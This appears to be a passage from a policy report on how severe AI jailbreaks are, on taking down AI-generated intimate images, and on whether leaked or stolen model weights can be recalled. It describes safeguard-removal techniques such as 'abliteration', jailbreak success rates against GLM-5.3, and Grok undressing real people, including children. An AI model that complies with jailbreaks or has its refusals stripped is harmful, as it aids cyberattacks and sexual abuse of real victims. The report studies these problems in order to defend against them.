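### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below.

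Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes and adds up the results:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
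| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might take great prompting skill and produce work that impresses a professional hacker, or it might be trivial to use and help only beginners. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

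The sum of the axis scores gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise but never lower. The grader may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no mitigation is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved ones. This rule prevents a company from accepting the scores and then citing special circumstances to lower the level, but it doesn't prevent a grader from scoring the axes too leniently.

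Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free logging component built into many programs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of digital assets were vulnerable when researchers found the flaw in late 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

If a jailbreak helps an attacker find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool can, the attacker alone learns of a way into a huge number of systems. The capability gain is high, and the other three axes determine how far the total score rises. If the same thing happens today, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Under the draft's rules, a zero on that axis ends the scoring, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0 even if it is widely available online and works on the first try.

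The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the available tools have changed. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and someone has to reassess it as tools improve. If five companies release equally capable models and people can jailbreak all of them, each company could also point to the other four and say that its own jailbreak adds little. Yet the public is worse off than if only one model were vulnerable. The scale would be more robust if graders compared a jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

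Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain and therefore zero overall. The company thus drafted a scale under which its main argument from June would have settled the dispute in its favor. The criterion is sensible, because a jailbreak does little damage if anyone can get the same help from a free tool. But it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the comparison with other models.

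### Comparison with other ways of scoring

Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, years after the patch, because CVSS rates the flaw itself. CJS instead rates how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. Missing details raise a software flaw's CVSS score, but CJS gives its lowest discoverability score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so the jailbreak's level could rise suddenly if the method leaked.

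Resilient Cyber argues that AI companies are about to repeat a mistake US agencies made with software flaws. For years, the agencies decided how fast to patch largely by CVSS score, even though the score leaves out a lot. CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that considers more of a flaw's circumstances. CJS has a similar gap, since none of its axes covers what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more serious in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

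CNAS published four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three resemble Anthropic's. "Universality" corresponds to breadth, "unlocks" covers how dangerous the resulting help is and whether people could get it elsewhere, and "diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, "depth", has no counterpart in the CJS scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, through a longer conversation or throughout a long agent task. With Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute went from a single-exchange jailbreak to one that worked throughout a long agent task in a matter of days, and the CJS axes would not directly register that change. The CNAS axes also cover every kind of danger, including weapons, whereas CJS covers only cyberattacks. But CNAS provides no numbers, so two people could apply its axes and still disagree about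 the overall result.

A scoring formula can even reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bounty program, gives each jailbreak 0 to 10 points. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects and 15% to the share of tested models. The other 60% goes equally to how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the output is. Take a jailbreak with full marks on those last two that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten:

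10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65.

0DIN scores a jailbreak as more serious if it works on many companies' models, and the score rises to 10 if it works on every vendor and model. On the CJS scale, the same wide reach might make the jailbreak look less serious, if graders decide that attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere. 0DIN's approach suits someone deciding how many companies to warn, while CJS is better for deciding whether one company must act immediately.

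### What has come into use

Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The program pays nothing. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these terms to outside pressure after the suspension, because Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks, which are not much less dangerous, still requires secrecy.

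Adoption of the scale itself has been slower. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a shared framework was only beginning to emerge, and called on other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. If companies published the level they gave each reported jailbreak, outsiders could see whether anyone relies on the scale.

The government's new clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks. On June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities.

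Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws that people have found with AI, through a platform developed with the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. It coordinates repairs but mostly can't order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions jailbreaks, but Gold Eagle may still reduce the harm they do, since a jailbroken model is less useful to an attacker if the flaws it can find already have patches.

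Another part of the order, which has had more effect on model releases, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under export law, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wide release in July. Such previews could catch a serious jailbreak early, but they don't provide a procedure for handling one found after release.

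### Who should do the scoring

A developer can grade a jailbreak report fastest because it has the model, the logs and the staff who built the safeguards, but it also loses sales and reputation if the grade is high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading if they publish their criteria and let researchers who disagree appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such case in published statistics, which would make it easy to spot a developer that habitually gave low grades.

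Officials have biases too. They would be blamed for an attack they failed to prevent, while most of the harm from a false alarm would fall on the company and its users. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued. This doesn't show that officials made the June decision in bad faith, but it is a good reason to want the government to publish criteria too.

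CNAS proposes a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two bodies would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak and variations of it, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk before the government chose a response. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The test on other companies' models is the most useful part, because it addresses the central factual question in the dispute over Fable 5, and only Anthropic published an answer to that question.

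Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to own the scale, since a scale owned by the companies it grades will always invite suspicion. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already drafting a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the essay's author is a founding member of that project. Testing groups can supply part of the evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked their safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A price is harder to dispute than a label such as "high", but it measures the difficulty of a jailbreak, not the damage that follows.

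Different organizations can take on these roles. A developer could issue a provisional severity level within hours and start mitigations, while CAISI or another outside tester checks the capability gain by running the same tasks on rival models. If the two disagree, both should record their scores and reasons. The government would still decide whether to restrict a model, but if it shut one down over a jailbreak that its own testers had graded low, it would have to explain why.

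## Does removing items help when a model keeps producing them?

Notice and takedown works best when an image is on a known site and the victim can identify it. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network needs a way to get it removed quickly. But removing the image doesn't change the AI system that produced it, and if the complaint is about something a model has learned, there may be no item to remove.

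### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives people who appear in intimate images a way to get them removed that doesn't depend on copyright. It covers real photographs and videos as well as "digital forgeries" made or altered with software, including AI. A forgery counts if a reasonable person could mistake it for an authentic picture of an identifiable person, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Public websites and apps must respond to removal requests if they mainly carry users' content or regularly publish or host such images, according to National Law Review.

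A valid request must be in writing and contain four things, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists:

1. the signature of the person in the image or a representative;
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image;
3. a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent;
4. contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. It can search for copies by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file with those of other uploads. The Act does not define "reasonable efforts", and Perkins Coie notes that privacy advocates have asked how far a platform must go in searching its users' material.

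Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act is stricter with platforms than the copyright procedure and gives less protection to whoever posted the image.

| | Copyright notice (section 512) | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner | The person in the image |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Check on false complaints | A declaration under penalty of perjury | A signed good-faith statement; the platform need not verify the claim or the sender's identity |
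| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice, then restoration | No set procedure |
| Cost of ignoring it | The host loses its protection from damages | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

A platform that receives a doubtful removal request has good reason to take the picture down anyway, because leaving up an unlawful image can bring a penalty. Platforms will therefore sometimes remove lawful posts. But fast removal matters a great deal to victims, since every extra hour an image stays online gives other people time to save copies.

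The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. That day it opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline or offer no way to request removal (FTC, 2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Soon afterwards the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. These steps show which companies the FTC is watching, but not how often platforms meet the deadline.

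### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress the people pictured, some of whom were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

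When Grok posted such a picture on X, a victim could report it like any other post. But the next request produced a new picture with a different fingerprint, so a search for identical copies would miss it. A user who made one image every minute could make 2,880 more by the end of a 48-hour removal period.

X first responded in early January, when its safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI, the company behind Grok, then changed the tool overnight, but it still worked for people who paid. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called this "totally unacceptable" in a statement in North Edinburgh News' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. By January 16, X had said that Grok would stop undressing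 real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

The last change prevented new images from being made, which takedown notices cannot do, but it applied only in some places. The law firm Katten reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, confirmed that X had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images. Ofcom's own February update reports this only as X's statement. It is even less clear how many existing images X removed and how quickly. Ofcom set out to investigate the speed of removal, among other things.

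Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. The European Commission followed on January 26 and the UK's data protection regulator on February 3. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called X's product change a "welcome development" but kept its case open.

The British case also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act let it examine how X handled the sharing of these images, but not how the separate Grok service created them. Since February 6 it has been illegal in the UK to create such an image or ask for one, but that offense is aimed at the person making the request.

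By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and was still gathering evidence (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The EU investigation was still undecided in December, according to Vergnolle. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Because EU law already required X to look for such risks in advance, she thinks Europe may need stronger enforcement more than new rules.

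### Rules for the generator

The FTC's letters to the nudify sites show that a takedown law does little to restrict the tools that generate the images. The agency objected that the sites appeared to give victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. A site could meet that objection by adding a complaint form and still keep its tool running.

The EU has since made rules for the tool. Until then, EU law had treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from putting an AI system on the market for the purpose of making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies also may not put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).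 Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The second prohibition matters more for general-purpose models such as Grok because their makers can always point to other purposes. It also resembles a product safety standard, because a regulator can test the system without waiting for a victim to find an image.

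A ban still has to be enforced against the people who run the tools. The day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but many of these sites may be as hard to pursue as the hosts that ignore copyright notices. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). Tools that run on downloaded models add another problem, which is how to withdraw the models themselves.

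Rules for generators can also block too much. A badly written rule can stop everyone from making a whole class of lawful pictures, far more than the one picture a mistaken takedown removes. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to have it struck down as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok, thinks xAI is probably right because the law is so broad.

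### Asking a model to forget

Some complaints are about what a model has learned. A woman may want a chatbot to stop giving out her home address, or a government may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin. Carozza and Nossel make a similar request when they ask that properly removed information stay out of a chatbot's later answers. Researchers call the attempt to meet such requests machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) brings together specialists in machine learning, law and policy to explain why it is so unlike deleting a file.

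Much of the early interest in removing data from trained models came from the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. In a database, a woman's address sits in a record that the company can find and delete without changing the others. A trained model has no such record. The weights that her address affected also depend on other examples, so nobody can delete the address alone. Deleting the whole model would work, but Bogen and colleagues consider that an extreme response to one person's request, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people or more.

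A concept is harder to remove than a fact. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. A developer can find a particular copyrighted picture of him in the training data, but the model may also have learned what he looks like from toys, costumes and written descriptions, so there is no specific set of files to remove.

The most thorough method is to remove the unwanted data from the training set and train a new model from scratch. This guarantees that data the new model never saw cannot have affected its weights. Retraining today's largest models is often prohibitively expensive, and more removal requests arrive after each retraining, though a company could handle them in batches.

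Researchers have looked for methods that take less computation than retraining the whole model. Some arrange the training so that removing an example means redoing only part of it. For instance, a developer might divide the data into portions, train a separate component on each, and retrain only the component whose portion contained the example. Other methods adjust the existing model's weights and come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the result is similar to a retrained model. Nearly all of these weight-adjusting methods were designed for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog", and they don't carry over easily to models that generate text or images.

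Even full retraining does not guarantee what the new model will produce, because models generalize beyond their examples. A developer could remove a paper on designing new viruses, and the retrained model might still give similar help by combining other sources. Retraining would have done even less for the people in the Grok pictures. Users supplied the victim's photograph with the request, so the model didn't need to have seen her before, only to have a general knowledge of bodies and clothing. Bogen and colleagues say a developer may still have to remove child sexual abuse material from the training data, even though removal alone is not enough.

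The alternative is to leave the knowledge in the model and suppress certain outputs, usually with a filter. Filters make the same two kinds of mistake as they do with jailbreaks. A filter that blocks a woman's name would also block answers about other people with the same name, and it could miss an answer that identified her by her job and street. A filter also can't control what people do with an answer that looks harmless. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they want policymakers to treat these methods as one part of a company's reasonable best efforts.

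Suppression is more promising when a company can give up a whole function. X could block a type of edit in Grok without making the model forget anyone. This is cruder than unlearning, and users may find ways around it, but it protects people who have never complained and whose names the company doesn't know.

### The case for takedown

Removing a fake nude still helps the victim, even if the tool could make another. Much of the harm comes from the picture circulating among people who know her, most of whom would never have made one themselves. Ferguson stressed this benefit in the FTC's announcement (2026), saying that the public "will have recourse" against exploitation and extortion.

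The FTC also suggests that platforms number each request so that victims can track it, and it uses complaints about platforms in its investigations. A company that ignored 1,000 valid requests could face penalties of about $53 million, so fixing its own image tool might be cheaper. But a company that removed every reported picture on time would owe nothing under this rule, however many new ones its tool produced.

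The Grok case is weak evidence that such records change products, because X altered the tool in January under pressure from the press, politicians and regulators, four months before platforms had to comply with the Take It Down Act. A smaller episode in Ofcom's investigation is better evidence. While analyzing its evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts could get past X's age checks for pornography, and X fixed the problem immediately.

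Takedown records would be more useful for this purpose if they identified the tool that made the image. None of the four required parts of a request covers this. Platforms could add an optional question and publish the totals, so that a regulator could see when hundreds of complaints on different sites involved the same generator. Many victims wouldn't know the answer, but some images carry a watermark or appear beneath the prompt that produced them.

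Records have helped in cases against individual users. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the national clearinghouse.

### Harms with no item to report

A chatbot can do serious harm in private conversations. It might give one user the wrong dose of a medicine, encourage another to stop eating, or help a third write malicious code. The company can delete its copy of an answer, but the user has already read it, and the next user may get the same advice in different words.

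Ofcom says the UK Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content don't apply to what a chatbot produces in such one-to-one conversations, unless the chatbot searches the internet or users can share the output with one another. Pornographic output does require age checks. Even an image can go unnoticed if the person who made it keeps it on a phone and the victim never learns that it exists.

A user who gets bad medical advice can send the developer a flaw report with the question, the answer and how often the mistake recurs. The developer can then try to correct the model for everyone. But a user who asked for help with a weapon and got it has no reason to report it, and the people in danger don't know about the conversation.

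## Can model weights be taken back once copied?

Deleting a file solves the problem only if nobody else has a copy, which is unlikely given how weights get out. Some developers publish them. In other cases, an authorized user passes them on or a thief copies them from the company's servers. The route affects whether the company has a legal claim and whether it knows who holds the file, but it makes almost no difference to what a holder can do with the model.

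### Published weights

A developer that regrets publishing a model can close its own download page and ask other sites to delete their copies. It often has no right to insist, because many open-weight licenses let anyone pass copies on. Even if those sites comply, people who have already downloaded the file keep it.

Releasing a new version, the usual remedy in software, also works poorly. Most people want a security patch because it protects them, but a patch that strengthens a model's safeguards restricts whoever installs it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old version.

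GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a recent example. In August 2026 Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by early September. Later that month Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favors Anthropic's products. But they also cite CAISI, which had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai could put a classifier in front of the model if it had the only copy,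 but it can't do that for copies on other people's machines.

Refusals that a developer trains into the weights before release are copied with the file, but anyone who has the file can edit them out. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer. The removal is called "abliteration", and the law firm Akerman warned in May 2026 that software now automates it for people with no specialist knowledge. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that when Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

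Trained refusals still stop people who download a model and use it unmodified. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should protect for longer, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for a user to recover. But a model can sometimes piece together material it was never shown, as the research on unlearning found, and a capable user could train it on what was left out.

### What a hosting site looks for

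Anyone who wants a model removed will probably start with Hugging Face, a site where users share models and training data. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai have dealt with disputed models. It describes moderating them as one of the trickiest problems that platforms have faced, because a model can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool.

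A moderator can judge a video by watching it, and a few models are nearly as easy to judge. In June 2026, the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools that targeted senior US political figures. A tool built to make fake nudes of one named person has essentially one use. But a general-purpose model that doesn't refuse requests might write ransomware for one user and answer a crime novelist's questions about poison for another. The file doesn't show how the model will be used, so a moderator has little to go on except the uploader's description.

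Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts also still offered models they promoted for cyberattacks, and the makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

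The policy's word "designed" may explain some of this. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, says removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". He has a point, since security professionals also need models that will discuss attacks. But if a site acts mainly on what uploaders write, uploaders can avoid removal by writing a blander description. The site could get better evidence by running the same set of harmful requests on every model it receives a complaint about. It would still have to decide whether to delete models that answered the requests or limit them to users whose identity it had checked.

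### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, someone on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. Users soon also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

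The copyright procedure was quick where it applied. On March 20 Meta sent GitHub a notice about one repository (a project's folder of files), alleging that all or most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. It could cover more than individually listed copies because it records which repository each copy came from.

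BitTorrent had no central host like GitHub for Meta to contact. Anyone who downloaded the file could also supply it to others, so Meta would have had to identify each of them, in whatever country they lived. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*).

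A court might also decide that copyright doesn't cover Meta's weights, because it protects works by human authors and nobody writes a model's weights by hand. A US host can mostly avoid this question because it doesn't judge the merits of a takedown notice. An uploader could contest the claim with a counter-notice, but few hobbyists would risk being sued by Meta in federal court.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how weights spread. It is of little use for estimating how much damage a leak does, because the model was weak by current standards and Meta itself published the weights of later Llama models.

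### Meta's notice to the Heretic Project

In 2026 a firm representing Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic Project, the group behind Weidmann's tool. The project removed every model derived from Meta's Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement. It is unclear what legal claim Meta made. The project also copied its code repository to a German site and said that more copies would follow and that it was developing technology to keep its models available without relying on any single provider.

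The people Meta wrote to complied promptly, but its notice did not reach anyone who had already downloaded the models. Anyone who had both the original Llama weights and the Heretic software could also make similar models again. The software is much easier to preserve than a model. Each release takes up only 200 to 300 kilobytes, according to a post by the Heretic Project, which has put the releases on a network that stores copies on many users' computers. A model with 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 130 gigabytes, several hundred thousand times as much.

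Modified copies are also harder to find. Platforms could look for known weights by their digital fingerprints, as they do with images. But training a model a little further, or storing its numbers less precisely to save space, changes the file's fingerprint and leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

### Why one surviving copy is enough

An invented example shows how hard complete removal would be. Suppose 500 copies of a model are in circulation, and suppose the developer has a 98% chance of getting each one deleted, independently of the others. This is a far better success rate than any developer could expect. On average 500 × 0.02 = 10 copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98 multiplied by itself 500 times:

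0.98^500 ≈ 0.000041, or about 1 in 24,000.

To have even a 50% chance of removing every copy, the developer would need a success rate of about 99.86% for each one.

The assumption of independence is wrong, and it can make complete removal seem either less or more likely than it is. Copies on the same site tend to disappear together, as when GitHub handled 403 repositories in one step. But the chance of removing a copy from a private hard drive that nobody knows about is close to zero, and a single such copy makes complete removal practically impossible.

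Deleting 490 of 500 copies of a model's weights leaves ten that can do everything the 500 could. Each can answer an unlimited number of questions, and its owner can copy it again in a few hours. A group that wants the model for an attack needs only one copy. By contrast, deleting 490 of 500 copies of an intimate photograph would be a real success, because far fewer people would see it.

### What removal still achieves

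Removal makes more difference to people who would not search hard. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but he still saw a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone on a popular site. A teenager curious about ransomware may give up if the first page of search results is empty. MacCarthy's argument for putting pressure on cloud companies is also strongest for casual users, because many of them can't afford the hardware a large model needs.

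The Heretic Project's planning supports this view. The project rated its infrastructure by how well it would withstand an attack, and marked access to its models in red because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face. A few people had uploaded some to a Chinese site by hand. If losing one American host would hurt the project, removing models from that host has some effect, but the effect will probably shrink because the threat of removal has already led the project to plan for more hosts in more countries.

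Removing open weights also harms people who use them for good purposes. Arditi's discovery came from looking inside models, which is difficult for outsiders when a company keeps the weights private. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find holes in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Open models also give customers a cheaper alternative to closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, found that in December 2024 the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the firm's combined benchmark measure, almost level with the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May.

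These benefits are a good argument against deleting whole categories of models, such as everything with a certain tag, but a weaker one against a host removing a single model that its makers promote for writing ransomware.

### Stolen weights

When intruders get into a company's network, its staff usually cut off their access, revoke the passwords and keys they may have taken, patch the flaw they used and warn the people affected. Several of these steps make what was stolen less useful. A password stops working once its owner changes it, and a bank can cancel a stolen card number. A developer can't disable stolen weights this way, because a copied model runs without contacting its developer. Breach response can stop the thief from coming back for the next model, but it can't stop them from using the copy they already have.

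A company may not find out that its weights have been copied. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy weights and leave without altering the original file. Meta knew about the LLaMA leak because the link was public, but a thief who can run the model privately has little reason to reveal the theft.

Almost all the useful work therefore has to happen before a theft. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND set out five security levels. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

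| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the world's leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The same state hackers when the weights are a top priority |

Defining levels by attacker prevents a company from earning a high rating with a long list of minor precautions. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company can then look for the easiest route that remains open. A guarded data center does little good if a copy of the weights is on a researcher's laptop. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says this still happens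 in some cases but expects companies to increasingly keep weights inside data centers.

A model's size helps its defenders. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. If the data center's equipment limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, which is still enough to send text answers to many customers at once, a thief on the network would need about 23 days to copy the file. The company would have three weeks to notice the traffic, which is far more useful than a plan for responding after the theft. But the limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

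SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft of requirements for data centers that could plausibly withstand such attackers. A task force is trying to turn SL5 into something companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, and others are developing highly secure computing clusters. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Outsiders would also need a way to check whether a company has reached the level it claims, since a successful theft might leave no sign.

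Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to build them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal the techniques and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. A rival that learns the techniques still needs chips and time to train a model, so the developer gets some warning that it would not get if the weights were stolen.

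### How much time control buys

Keeping weights secret delays the spread of a capability until somebody publishes an equally good model. Several analysts have estimated this delay by checking how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open models get now.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
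| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability, average gap | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, which is for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its four-month average on an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on that version, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

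*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do on a new problem. The estimates in the table may therefore be somewhat low.

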